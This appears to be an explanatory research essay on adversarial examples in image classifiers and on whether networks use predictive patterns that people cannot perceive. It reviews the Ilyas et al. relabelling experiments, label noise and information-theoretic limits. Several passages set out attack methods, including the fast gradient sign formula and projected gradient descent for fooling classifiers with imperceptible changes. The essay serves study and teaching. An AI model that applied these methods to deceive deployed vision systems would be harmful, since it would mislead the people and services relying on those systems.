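# Human Perceptual Limits and What Learned Systems Can Represent: The Evidence from Non-Robust Features

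## What it means for a pattern to be invisible to people

Machine learning systems learn from examples to sort images, texts and measurements, and they can use patterns that people don't notice. The most closely studied cases come from image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed set of categories. *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024) shows a photograph of a vase of flowers that a neural network labels correctly. Adding a faint pattern resembling static across the whole picture makes the network label it a cat with high confidence, while people still see a vase. Digital images store each pixel's intensity on a scale from 0 to 255, and such a change can work even if no pixel moves by more than 2 levels. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example, meaning an input with a small, deliberately chosen change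 that makes a model give a different answer although people see the same thing as before.

### How a classifier learns and how an attack works

To a computer, a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers. A classifier is a function that turns this list into a score for each category, using a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Training needs labelled examples and a loss, a number that is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low score. Gradient descent works out whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the loss, then moves all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this many times, without reference to what a person would look at.

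*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function that takes the input and returns a number. How furry an animal looks is a feature, and so is a weighted sum of pixels in an arrangement nobody has a word for. If either one is correlated with the label, training can lower the loss by using it, and training doesn't inherently favor features people recognize, such as ears or a tail.

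Attackers apply the same calculation to the image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, hold the parameters fixed and work out, for every pixel, whether a slightly higher or lower value would raise the loss. They then move every pixel by the same small amount in the harmful direction. With x for the image, y for its correct label, θ for the parameters and J for the loss, the change is

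η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

where ∇ₓ J, the gradient, lists the slope of the loss for each pixel value, and "sign" keeps only the plus or minus. The number ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change allowed to any pixel. In a demonstration on GoogLeNet, an image classifier, they set ε to 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy explain why such small changes can alter a model's output by starting with a model that adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight. If there are n inputs and the weights have average size m, then moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight shifts the total by εmn. No input changes by more than ε, but the shift in the total grows with the number of inputs. For 150,528 inputs and an ε of 0.007, the shift is about 1,054m. Random noise of the same strength mostly cancels out and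 would typically shift the total by about 3m if the weights are of similar size, which is why it does much less harm. Goodfellow and colleagues call the effect "accidental steganography" because the total responds to whatever signal best matches the weights, even when other signals in the picture are much stronger. Deep networks are not simple sums, but their usual building blocks behave in a nearly linear way because that makes them easier to train.

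The same paper also describes an attack on a model that is actually linear, one that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. The attack raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Each pixel could change by up to a quarter of the full range from black to white, so the change was clearly visible, but people can still read such digits easily. The added pattern has no obvious connection with 3s or 7s.

A stronger attack, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps, recomputing the gradient after each one and pulling any pixel changed by more than ε back to that limit. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images. The final losses clustered tightly, which suggests the attack gets close to the worst change a gradient-based attack can find, though a rare worse one could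 still exist.

### Training against the attack

Adversarial training builds the attack into the learning process. Ordinary training seeks parameters that make the average loss small; in the formulation of Mądry and colleagues, adversarial training seeks parameters that make the average *worst-case* loss small:

minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum, over changes δ within the budget, of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

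L is again the loss. In practice, the trainer attacks each batch of images using the current network, then takes an ordinary training step on the attacked images with their correct labels. If an attacker can break a feature's link with the label without exceeding ε, that feature no longer helps lower the loss, and training discourages the network from using it. The result is a robust model, as opposed to a standard model, which engineers train only for accuracy.

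Adversarial training reduces errors on adversarial examples but does not eliminate them. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to cut a handwriting classifier's error rate on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Photographs are harder. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with standard ones. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories, thirty robust models averaged 73.1% accuracy on unaltered pictures and 46.7% on pictures attacked with a budget of 4 steps out of 255. Their accuracy on unaltered pictures was 8.5 percentage points below that of standard models with the same architecture. One would expect this drop if the features that adversarial training discourages carry real information about the label. But the drop is weak evidence by itself, because resisting attacks is also a harder task, and Mądry and colleagues found that it requires networks with considerably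 more capacity.

Robustness also does not make a network sort pictures as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust networks gave opposite answers, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. The four networks used to make the images matched people about half the time, but the design forces that average, since each choice matched one network in the pair and not the other. The results for 17 other robust networks, which were not used to make the images, are more informative. These networks agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

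Larger models and more data have reduced the vulnerability without removing it. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models on visible alterations that don't stop people from recognizing what a picture shows, such as geometric patterns laid over it. Ten times more training data lowered the attacks' success rate by about 3 percentage points, and a model ten times larger lowered it by about 13. On an easier task with ten categories, six people shown one of the hardest patterns stayed above 93% accuracy at every strength. Models that combine images with language have the same weakness. According to *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), attacks on them work mainly through the component that encodes the image.

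### From flaw to regularity

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues searched for the change to an image that would most increase a network's error, and found that changes too small for people to see could alter the label the network gave it. Other networks, including ones with a different design or different training data, often mislabeled the same altered images, now called adversarial examples. Early accounts treated them as a defect. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote of "blind spots" and compared classifiers to a Potemkin village, because they work on naturally occurring data but fail outside it. Others blamed the geometry of high-dimensional spaces or chance fluctuations in the training set. In 2019 Ilyas and colleagues proposed instead that adversarial examples exploit regularities that people do not perceive but that predict the label, even in new images. Their main evidence was an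 experiment in which networks learned successfully from images whose labels looked wrong to people. The proposal would also explain why several networks mislabel the same image, since networks with similar training data would learn similar regularities. Ilyas and colleagues allowed that some adversarial examples have other causes, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates those that use predictive features of the data from "adversarial bugs", which are irregular blind spots of a single network.

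### Four human limits

If the 2019 proposal is even partly right, some networks use information that people miss. People can miss a pattern at several points, and the word "perceptual" doesn't distinguish between them.

The senses register only part of what reaches them. Human eyes have three classes of cone, the receptor cells for colour, which reduce the spectrum of a light to three numbers. A television can therefore show yellow by mixing red and green light, and a viewer cannot distinguish the mixture from light of a single yellow wavelength. Vision scientists use the term metamers for stimuli that differ physically but look identical. *Foveated metamers of the early visual system* (Broderick, Rufo and colleagues, 2026) explains that later stages of vision cannot recover what an earlier stage has discarded, so practice would not help a viewer tell metamers apart. The eye also has limited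 resolution. *Resolution limit of the eye* (Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk, 2025) reports an average limit of 94 pixels per degree of visual angle for black-and-white patterns and 53 for yellow and violet ones, measured by sliding a display towards and away from 18 observers. It estimates that an 8K television offers little benefit to anyone sitting more than 1.3 screen heights away. A learned system is not bound by these limits if its input comes from an instrument with more colour bands or finer resolution.

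People also fail to tell apart some things that their senses register. Two frames of static on an untuned television differ almost everywhere, and the eye picks up many of the differences, but nobody could say which frame was which. Broderick and colleagues attribute such losses to the visual system averaging over patches of the scene, which grow larger away from the centre of gaze. They synthesised pictures that differ greatly from an original photograph but look identical to it for most observers who keep their eyes on the centre. Observers can see the difference when they look straight at the altered regions. The vase that becomes a cat is probably another example. Elsayed and Mozer found that people who had to choose the more cat-like of two altered pictures picked the expected one more often than chance, although they felt they were guessing. Some trace of the change must therefore have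 entered the eye, and what people can tell apart depends partly on how they are asked.

People often recognise a smell, and may even know what sort of thing it comes from, without being able to name it. Capkan and Yildirim (2025), in *Cues for odor naming affect performance and brain connectivity*, cite earlier findings that people correctly name fewer than half of common odours, compared with more than 90% of objects from familiar categories such as fruit or vehicles. Much of machine learning depends on human labels, so a distinction that nobody can label is hard to teach in this way. But someone who writes "cat" under a photograph supplies only the category, and need not have noticed any of the features that go with it. Labels can also come from a later event or a separate measurement, without anyone judging the picture.

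Finally, people may be able to see a pattern but not understand it. For chess positions with only a few pieces left, programs have worked backwards from every possible checkmate and stored the best move in each position. ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022) lists a forced mate of 262 moves with six pieces on the board, one of 549 moves with seven, and a longest solution of 584 moves among eight-piece endings without pawns. Anyone who knows the rules can see these positions, tell them apart and name each move, but even strong players can't explain most of the moves in a way that would let them find the next one themselves. These tables come from exhaustive calculation and involve no learning, so the example is evidence about human limits but not about what learned systems can represent.

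A remedy for one of these limits may not help with another. An infrared camera with a false-colour display can make a pattern both visible and easy to grasp, but a sharper picture of the chessboard would not help anyone.

### Three claims about a learner

Statements about what a machine "can see" are just as ambiguous. In the weakest sense, a system *could represent* a pattern, meaning that some setting of its parameters would compute it. By the universal approximation theorem, a network with a single hidden layer (a layer of units between input and output) can approximate any function to any accuracy if the layer has enough units. Goodfellow and colleagues used this result to defend deep networks. They argued that such networks can at least represent functions that resist attack, but that the theorem does not guarantee that training will find one.

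Even if a network can represent a pattern, training may not find it, and parity is an example. A parity rule tests whether the number of ones at chosen positions in a string of ones and zeros is odd. Flipping any one of the chosen digits reverses the answer, so in random strings, knowing only some of them gives no information about it, and gradient descent gets almost no signal. Networks whose size grows only in proportion to the string's length can compute parity. Yet *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) proves that gradient descent cannot learn the whole family of parity rules in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with that length. Results of this type leave open the possibility that only a few rules are hard. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) addresses much of this gap by proving that, for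 any fixed parity rule over enough digits, a slightly noisy form of gradient descent on networks with one hidden layer fails to learn anything meaningful. A child who can count could apply the same rule once told it, so a rule that is hard to learn by training need not be hard for people to apply.

The strongest claim is that an existing system *relies on* the pattern. This is a claim about one particular trained network, and the direct way to test it is to change only the pattern and see whether the network's answer changes. An adversarial example is a crude test of this kind. It shows that the answer depends on something in the added static, but not what that something is or whether it would help to classify new images. A network also may not rely on a pattern that it could represent. A standard model and a robust model with the same architecture can represent exactly the same functions,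 but adversarial training pushes the robust model away from patterns that the standard model uses.

Whether a human limit also constrains a learner may depend on the limit (on registering, telling apart, labelling or understanding a pattern) and on whether we are asking what the learner could represent, what its training would find, or what it relies on once trained. Human eyesight plays no part in the universal approximation theorem, but a lack of labels could well keep training from finding a pattern. A failure to understand a pattern may make no difference to the system but leave people unable to say what it relies on.

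## What information theory and statistics allow

### Two reductions of one signal

A digital image is a record of some light, and a viewer and a network each reduce that record to something smaller. Call the record X, and call the fact to be judged Y, for example whether a plant has a disease. The viewer's eyes and brain turn X into a percept, H. A network turns X into a representation, R, the list of numbers from which it calculates its answer. Mutual information, written I, is the average number of bits by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If H and R depend on Y only through X, a theorem called the data processing inequality gives

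I(Y; H) ≤ I(Y; X)  and  I(Y; R) ≤ I(Y; X)

No processing, by neurons or by software, can add information about Y that the record lacks. But the theorem does not determine whether I(Y; H) or I(Y; R) is larger, because the network does not compute its representation R from the viewer's percept H. Suppose X consists of two independent fair coin tosses, the viewer can perceive only the first, and the network keeps only the second. If Y is the result of the second toss, the percept carries 0 bits about it and the representation carries 1. If Y is the result of the first, these values are reversed.

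A comparison between a person and a network has to give both the same record. Someone standing in a greenhouse can turn a leaf over, but a network cannot recover from a photograph what the camera did not capture. When both start from the same photograph, the person begins to lose information in the eye. *An image reconstruction framework for characterizing initial visual encoding* lists losses from imperfect optics, the limited number and types of cones, and noise in the cones' responses.

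The simplest case is a sensor that records what the eye never receives. *The effect of multispectral image fusion enhancement on human efficiency* (Bittner, Schill et al., 2017) shows one scene in visible light and in thermal infrared. The visible picture has fences, trees and roads. The thermal picture loses most of these but shows a glowing human body that a viewer could miss in the visible one. A network that receives the thermal picture has information about Y, whether somebody is there, that a viewer could not get from the visible picture however long they looked.

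Many-band cameras can also reveal more within the visible range. *Pre-symptomatic detection of wheat stem rust using hyperspectral imaging and deep learning* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used images of wheat seedlings in 106 narrow bands between 450 and 874 nanometres. The network that did best on the early days detected the fungus with an F1-score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect) of 0.94 four days after infection and 0.99 after five, before visible symptoms appear on day six or seven. For early detection, the networks relied mainly on blue and green light, from 480 to 550 nanometres. People can see this light, but their cones add it up over broad ranges of wavelengths, which probably hides the small differences that the camera recorded.

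The evidence for early detection is thin. The test images came from two pots, with 24 images a day, so some other difference between the pots could account for part of the score. Two of the seven networks found no infected plants on day four. Zhu and colleagues also didn't ask people to judge the same images; they took the timing of visible symptoms from earlier work.

### How much of the signal people use

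Vision scientists can measure how much of the available information a person uses by comparing the person with an ideal observer, a calculated decision rule that achieves the best possible performance on a task. They express performance as d′ ("d-prime"), the separation between two alternatives in units of the noise that blurs them. As *Posterior Probability Matching and Human Perceptual Decision Making* defines it,

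efficiency = (d′ human / d′ ideal)²

The ratio of the observer's d′ to the ideal d′ is squared because d′ grows with the square root of the number of independent measurements. An observer who uses 25 of 100 equally good measurements has half the ideal d′, and squaring that ratio gives 25%, the fraction of measurements used.

People are quite efficient at some tasks and much less so at others. *Evidence for a Global Sampling Process in Extraction of Summary Statistics* cites efficiencies of up to about 50%. *Discrimination tasks in simulated low-dose CT noise* (Abbey, Samuelson and colleagues, 2023) reports 10% to 40% for six people without medical training who judged the size, edges or interior of simulated lung lesions. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that each person chose the right one of two images about 80% of the time. By the formula above, an ideal observer would have been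 right on the same images about 91% of the time where human efficiency was 40%, and more than 99% where it was 10%. *Human Efficiency for Recognizing 3-D Objects in Luminance Noise* (Tjan, Braje and colleagues, 1995) reports 3% to 8% for naming simple solids, such as a cone or a pyramid, in visual noise.

People are even less efficient at identifying words. Dubois, Poeppel and Pelli (2013), in *Seeing and Hearing a Word*, put efficiency at about 20% for detecting a brief striped pattern or tone and about 1% for identifying a four-letter word, whether printed or spoken. They defined efficiency as the signal energy the ideal observer needs divided by the energy a person needs, which agrees with the squared ratio when the possible signals are known and the noise is white. At 1%, a reader needs 100 times as much energy as the ideal observer, or ten times the contrast. For a fixed number of possible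 words, an ideal observer needs no more energy to identify a long word than a short one, but people need nearly twice as much when a printed word has twice as many letters.

Dubois and colleagues attribute most of the loss in efficiency to the way people combine parts. They take efficiency for a single feature to be at least 20%, so combining the features of a short word must reduce it by a further factor of 20 or more. The same observers, however, combined the sight and sound of a word fairly efficiently. Dubois and colleagues conclude from a survey of 23 papers that people combine cues well only when they perceive the cues as aspects of one object, and that adjacent letters count as different objects.

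Random variation inside the visual system also lowers efficiency, so low efficiency does not always mean that people overlook part of the picture. An ideal observer requires exact knowledge of the signals and the noise, which researchers have for stimuli they generate themselves but not for photographs of cats. In tasks with these artificial stimuli, people fail to use most of the available information, even when their eyes can easily detect every part of the signal.

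### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues give definitions that apply to photographs as well. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and scale each feature f so that across the data it has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The feature is useful if

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

where E is the average over the data. The product y · f(x) is positive whenever the feature points towards the correct label. A useful feature is robust if it passes the same test after an attacker has made the worst change δ that the budget allows to every image:

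E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful feature is non-robust if this second average is negative, which means that after the attack the feature points, on average, to the wrong label.

These definitions depend on human perception only through the choice of budget. If the budget contains only changes that people can't see, an attacker can reverse a non-robust feature without changing what people see, so what they see cannot determine the feature's value. But a feature that people can't perceive isn't always non-robust. A body's glow in a thermal image would survive small changes to the pixels, which makes it a robust feature, but the unaided eye can't detect the infrared light that produces it.

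The definitions also include some features that carry no hidden information. For example, a feature could be the sum of a visible, useful quantity, such as the shape of the ears, and a large multiple of some fragile number unrelated to the label. The ear shape keeps the sum correlated with the label, while the fragile number lets an attacker reverse that correlation. The sum therefore counts as useful and non-robust, although everything predictive in it is visible. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge this gap and rely on their experiments with real images to exclude such cases.

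### Many weak features

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed an artificial task in which many imperceptibly weak features together predict the label better than one obvious feature. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The obvious feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Each of the d weak features is normally distributed with mean 3y/√d and standard deviation 1. With d = 10,000, each mean is 0.03y.

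The sign of a single weak feature matches the label about 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 leaves the mean at 0.03y but shrinks the standard deviation to 1/√10,000 = 0.01. The average's mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero on the correct side, and its sign matches the label about 99.87% of the time. An attacker who can shift each feature by 0.06 can change every mean from 0.03y to −0.03y, which reduces the match rate to about 0.13%. The same shift is too small to reverse the clear feature, which would take a change of more than 1.

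Nobody would notice such a shift in any one weak feature, because 0.06 is 6% of the feature's ordinary variation from one example to the next. The two categories are just as hard to tell apart on a single feature. At the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and 80% power), a researcher would need about 4,400 examples of each category to establish that the feature differs between them at all. Yet the sum of all 10,000 nearly always settles the label from one example. People combine separate parts poorly, so the sum might escape them as well. On this task the ideal d′ from the weak features is 6, and a person with the 1% efficiency that Dubois and colleagues measured for words would have a d′ of 0.6 and be right about 62% of the time. (No one has run this test on people; the figure is only an illustration.)

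A more sophisticated classifier cannot avoid the problem. In unaltered data, the clear feature and the average of the weak ones disagree almost only when the clear feature is wrong, so a very accurate classifier must follow the weak ones. An attack on an example whose clear feature is right produces the same kind of disagreement, and the classifier makes an error because it still follows the weak ones. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with an error rate of at most e on unaltered data has an accuracy of at most 19e under this attack, where 19 is 0.95/0.05. A classifier that is right 99% of the time on unaltered data therefore has at most 19% accuracy under attack, while one that uses only the clear feature has 95% accuracy in both conditions. More data would not help, because the conflict comes from the data distribution.

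The example depends on the weak features varying independently. If the noise in every pair of features had a correlation of just 0.001, averaging the features would give the right answer only about 82% of the time, because averaging does not cancel noise that they all share. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly correlated, so 150,528 pixel values provide fewer than 150,528 independent pieces of evidence. The example proves that a pattern can be almost perfectly predictive even when each part of it is invisible on its own, but it does not show how common such patterns are in real images.

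### The data's distances and ours

An attack's budget needs a measure of size. The usual ones treat all pixels alike, and Ilyas and colleagues call them a human-selected notion of similarity. Their second model compares such a measure with the distances that matter for the data. Images of the two categories follow bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions with opposite means, yμ, and a common covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the data vary in each direction. The most accurate classifier answers with

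sign( xᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ )

The inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ makes the classifier measure each difference relative to the usual variation in its direction, so a tiny change counts as large where the data vary little.

In a simple example, each input consists of two numbers. The first has a mean of +1 or −1, depending on the category, and a standard deviation of 0.5. The second has a mean of +0.1 or −0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Each mean is two standard deviations from zero, so the two numbers are equally informative. A classifier that uses both is about 99.8% accurate. It computes 4 times the first number plus 40 times the second. Starting from a typical positive example, (1, 0.1), an attacker would have to change the first number by 2 or the second by only 0.2 to reverse the answer. Both changes are four standard deviations, but the first is ten times as large in ordinary distance. If 0.2 is too small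 for people to see, the second number is a non-robust feature.

Ilyas and colleagues express the vulnerability as a formula. They let the attacker make any change but charge a price C for its size. If σᵢ is the variance of the data along direction i, the attack raises the loss by

the sum over i of [ ( Cσᵢ / (Cσᵢ − 1) )² − 1 ]

A direction with Cσᵢ = 10 adds about 0.23 to this sum, while one with Cσᵢ = 2 adds 3. For a fixed total variance, the sum is smallest when the data vary equally in all directions, in which case the two kinds of distance agree.

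In this model, adversarial training still learns the correct means, but it learns a covariance blended with the identity matrix, as if the data varied more than they do in the low-variance directions. If the blend is fairly strong (1/λ = 0.1 in the formula Ilyas and colleagues use), the weights in the two-number example change from 4 and 40 to about 2.3 and 0.9. The smallest change that reverses the answer for the typical example grows from 0.2 to almost 1, and accuracy on unaltered data drops from 99.8% to about 98.1%. The classifier uses less of the real information in the data, but its distances are closer to the ones people chose. A loss of accuracy is not inevitable, since they also describe similar data for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists but ordinary training settles on a fragile one. Equal distances in pixel space also match only roughly what people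 perceive as similar.

### Whether human labels pass on human limits

So far, no person has come between the record and the network's answer. Most image classifiers, however, learn from labels that people assigned, so the fact reaches the network through a picture, a person's perception of it and a label. If people cannot tell picture A from picture B, they will give each label to A as often as to B. Training rewards matching the labels, so with enough data a network would give A and B the same scores. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats labelling as a measurement with its own structured errors, and so holds that the reliability of labels constrains what supervised models can learn. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove a version of this bound in *Transcendence*. If every source answers every kind of question equally often, a model that exactly reproduces the mixture of their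 answers never does better on average than the best source.

The argument limits a network's answers more than the features it uses to reach them, as the task of Tsipras and colleagues shows. Suppose a labeller perceives only the clear feature and copies it, so that 5% of the labels are wrong. A network that receives all 10,001 numbers can match these labels perfectly by copying the clear feature, and it will then be right 95% of the time. If the clear feature is removed from the network's input, the labels are still right 95% of the time and their errors are unrelated to the weak features, so the best prediction of the label is the sign of the weak features' average. A network that learns this rule is right about 99.87% of the time, using features the labeller never perceived.

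What a learner inherits from its teacher therefore depends on whether it can reproduce the teacher's mistakes. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) reaches this conclusion for a family of linear learners. It finds that a teacher's value depends on how its errors relate to the way the student learns, and that unlabelled data alone cannot reveal that value. All its experiments use synthetic data.

Labels do not have to come from what a person sees. Zhu and colleagues knew which wheat was infected because researchers had inoculated it, and hospital records can similarly supply labels for scans. Such labels may also be wrong, but human eyesight does not limit their accuracy.

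A network can also learn without labels, for instance by predicting a hidden part of a picture from the rest. *Position* (2026) argues that human supervision still enters such learning through the choice of data and learning objectives. People mostly photograph things they notice, and training a network to treat a picture and a recoloured copy as the same tends to make it discard colour. These choices influence which patterns a network learns, but they do not confine it to patterns that people can perceive.

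Even labels that come from people can contain more information than any one labeller has, because independent errors cancel. Suppose labellers make mistakes at random, with every wrong category equally likely. With K categories, the correct one remains the most common label as long as the error rate is below (K − 1)/K, which is 90% for ten categories. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that below this threshold certain networks approach the best possible accuracy as the data grow. In an earlier experiment, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (*Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, 2017) added 100 randomly labelled examples of handwritten digits for each correctly labelled one. The correct digit then had about 10.9% of the labels and each wrong digit about 9.9%, yet the network's accuracy exceeded 90%.

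The same effect lets a model outperform the people it imitates. Zhang and colleagues trained one model on chess games by players rated up to 1000 and another on games by players rated up to 1300. Both models played at about 1500, but only when they nearly always played their most probable move, which amounts to a majority vote among the players. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, which Zhang and colleagues link to less variety in its data. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, trained a language model on text from 100 simulated sources, each right about only 20% of a set of invented facts. The model correctly answered more than 80% of questions about those facts.

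These results concern labellers' mistakes and ignorance, not the limits of their eyesight, but the same arithmetic would apply to any pattern that slightly influences their answers. If each labeller chose correctly between two options 51.2% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote of 10,000 labellers would be correct about 99% of the time. Elsayed and Mozer's results suggest that some adversarial changes do slightly influence people's answers.

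Averaging cannot remove an error that all labellers share. If two lights produce identical responses in everyone's cones, adding more labellers does not help distinguish them. Abreu and colleagues note that non-experts often share misconceptions, so a majority can be reliably wrong. They find that a model can still do well if the sources who know a subject write about it more than the others do, but no such experts exist where a limit is common to all human eyes. Shared errors also affect testing, because a network that gives the right answer where every labeller was wrong is marked wrong. Tests based on human labels can therefore fail to show that a network has surpassed the labellers.

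The bound also holds in practice when data are scarce. Priebe and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both assume unlimited data in their proofs, and Rolnick and colleagues found that the training set has to grow as the proportion of random labels rises. When the correct label leads by a small margin, halving that margin roughly quadruples the number of labels needed to detect it.

Finally, a pattern can be fully present in the data and still be too hard for a learner with limited computing time to find, as parity rules are for gradient descent.

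## Training on images whose labels look wrong to people

Only experiments can establish whether photographs contain predictive patterns that people cannot see. Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which, as far as they could manage, only such patterns predicted the correct categories.

### The relabelling procedure

The main experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs of only 32 by 32 pixels in ten equally large categories, such as dog, frog and truck. The procedure has four steps:

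1. Train a standard network on the 50,000 training images with their correct labels.
2. Pick a target category for each training image, and use projected gradient descent to alter the image slightly so that the network puts it in that category.
3. Label the altered image with the target category, and set the original image and label aside.
4. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images and their new labels, then test it on untouched images with their true labels.

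A picture that anyone would call a dog can therefore enter the new training set labeled "frog". The changes to a picture were limited as a whole, so that the square root of the sum of their squares could not exceed 0.5, with every value on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest allowed change, spread evenly over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture, would move each one by about 2.3 steps on a 0-to-255 scale. Ilyas and colleagues print samples in which the altered pictures look almost identical to the originals, but they did not test human observers.

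The experiment had two versions, which differed in how the target labels were chosen. In the random version, every category is equally likely to be the target, so a picture of a dog may be labeled "ship" or "frog", and one time in ten it keeps the label "dog". The labels then have almost no connection with what people see in the pictures. A network that could learn only from visible content should be right on about 10% of the test images, which is chance.

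In the fixed version, each category takes the label of the next one in the list, so all dogs are labeled "frog" and all frogs are labeled "horse". Visible content now predicts the training labels perfectly, but the same rule gives wrong labels on the test images. A network that learned to output "frog" whenever it detected a dog's shape would get every unmodified dog wrong, and its accuracy would be close to 0%. The fixed version is the stricter test because, to beat chance, a network has to follow the non-robust features on many images where the visible features indicate a different label.

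### What the new networks learned

Ilyas and colleagues also ran the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet that they grouped into nine broad categories. The accuracies on untouched test images were as follows.

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random relabelling | 63.3% | 87.9% |
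| Altered images, fixed relabelling | 43.7% | 64.4% |
| Guessing evenly among the categories | 10% | 11% |

The CIFAR-10 results are easier to interpret than the Restricted ImageNet results, because 118 of the 203 ImageNet categories in Restricted ImageNet are dog breeds. If the test pictures are spread evenly over those categories, a network that always answered "dog" would be correct about 58% of the time. A network would not learn to do this from the relabelled data, because random relabelling makes all labels equally common and the fixed shift makes a label other than "dog" the most common. But a network that did well only on dogs could still get a high score.

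On CIFAR-10, the network trained on the fixed version gave the true label for 43.7% of the test images, the shifted label that the visible content had predicted in training for 16.2%, and some other label for the remaining 40%. Its answers matched the non-robust features more than twice as often as the visible ones, although both had predicted its training labels.

As a control, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure with a robust network in the first step. An attack with such a small budget rarely changes a robust network's answer, so it adds few non-robust features of the target category to the image. The new network then gave the true label for only 5.8% of the test images and the shifted label for 65.5%. Without useful non-robust features in the altered images, it learned to match the visible content with the wrong labels.

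### Taking the non-robust features out

A companion experiment tested whether ordinary training would produce a robust network if non-robust features were removed from the data. Ilyas and colleagues took a robust network and recorded the values in its second-to-last layer for each training image, treating these values as the network's features. For each training image, they then took a different, randomly chosen image and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 steps until it produced nearly the same values. They gave the adjusted image the label of the training image it matched. Anything left over from the starting image was unrelated to that label, so it could not help a network learn.

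They made a second set in the same way from a standard network's values. The table gives accuracy on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, both unaltered and attacked at two perturbation budgets.

| Training | Untouched | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, on original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, on original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Standard, on images rebuilt from a robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
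| Standard, on images rebuilt from a standard network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Standard training on the "robustified" images in the third row produced much more resistance to attack than standard training on the originals, although the training itself used no adversarial examples. The training data therefore account for some of the vulnerability. The images in the fourth row mostly resemble the unrelated pictures the procedure started from, so their labels also look wrong, but training on them still gave 87.7% accuracy. They are weaker evidence about invisible patterns than the relabelled images, because the procedure did not limit the size of the changes.

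Training on the robustified images is not a substitute for adversarial training. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, made their own version with a smaller network and tested it with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. Accuracy was 18.93% with a budget of 0.5, and 12.37% when each pixel could change by up to 4 steps out of 255. The first figure is not far below the 21.9% in the table, so the two groups differ more in their conclusions than in their measurements. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* also reports some robustness from this kind of data.

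Part of the shortfall comes from the difference between rebuilt and natural images. Under attacks with a budget of 0.25, the network of Ilyas and colleagues correctly classified 77% of the images in its training set, 62% of new images rebuilt in the same way, and 48% of ordinary test images.

### Which networks the attacks transfer to

Attacks made for one network can also fool others, an effect known as transfer. If this happens because the networks have learned similar non-robust features, then network designs that learn more from the relabelled images should also be easier to fool with attacks made for the network that guided the relabelling. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with five designs: VGG-16, Inception-v3, ResNet-18, DenseNet and ResNet-50. They trained each on fixed-version images made with a ResNet-50, and separately measured how often attacks on that ResNet-50 fooled a standard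 network of each design.

Accuracies after training on the relabelled images were between 25% and 50%, and transfer rates were between 60% and 100%. The attacks more often fooled the designs that learned more from the relabelled images. This also held when an attack counted as successful only if it produced one particular wrong answer. The prediction held, but the test covered only five designs, including the one that had guided the relabelling. Similar designs might learn similar features whatever the data, so the result does not show how much of the similarity comes from the photographs.

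### Leakage of visible features

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published six comments on the work, with replies. According to *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), two of the commentators, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were sceptical at first, but each wrote new code and reproduced the fixed-version result. Goh also reproduced the random version. After this, the dispute was mainly about what the results meant.

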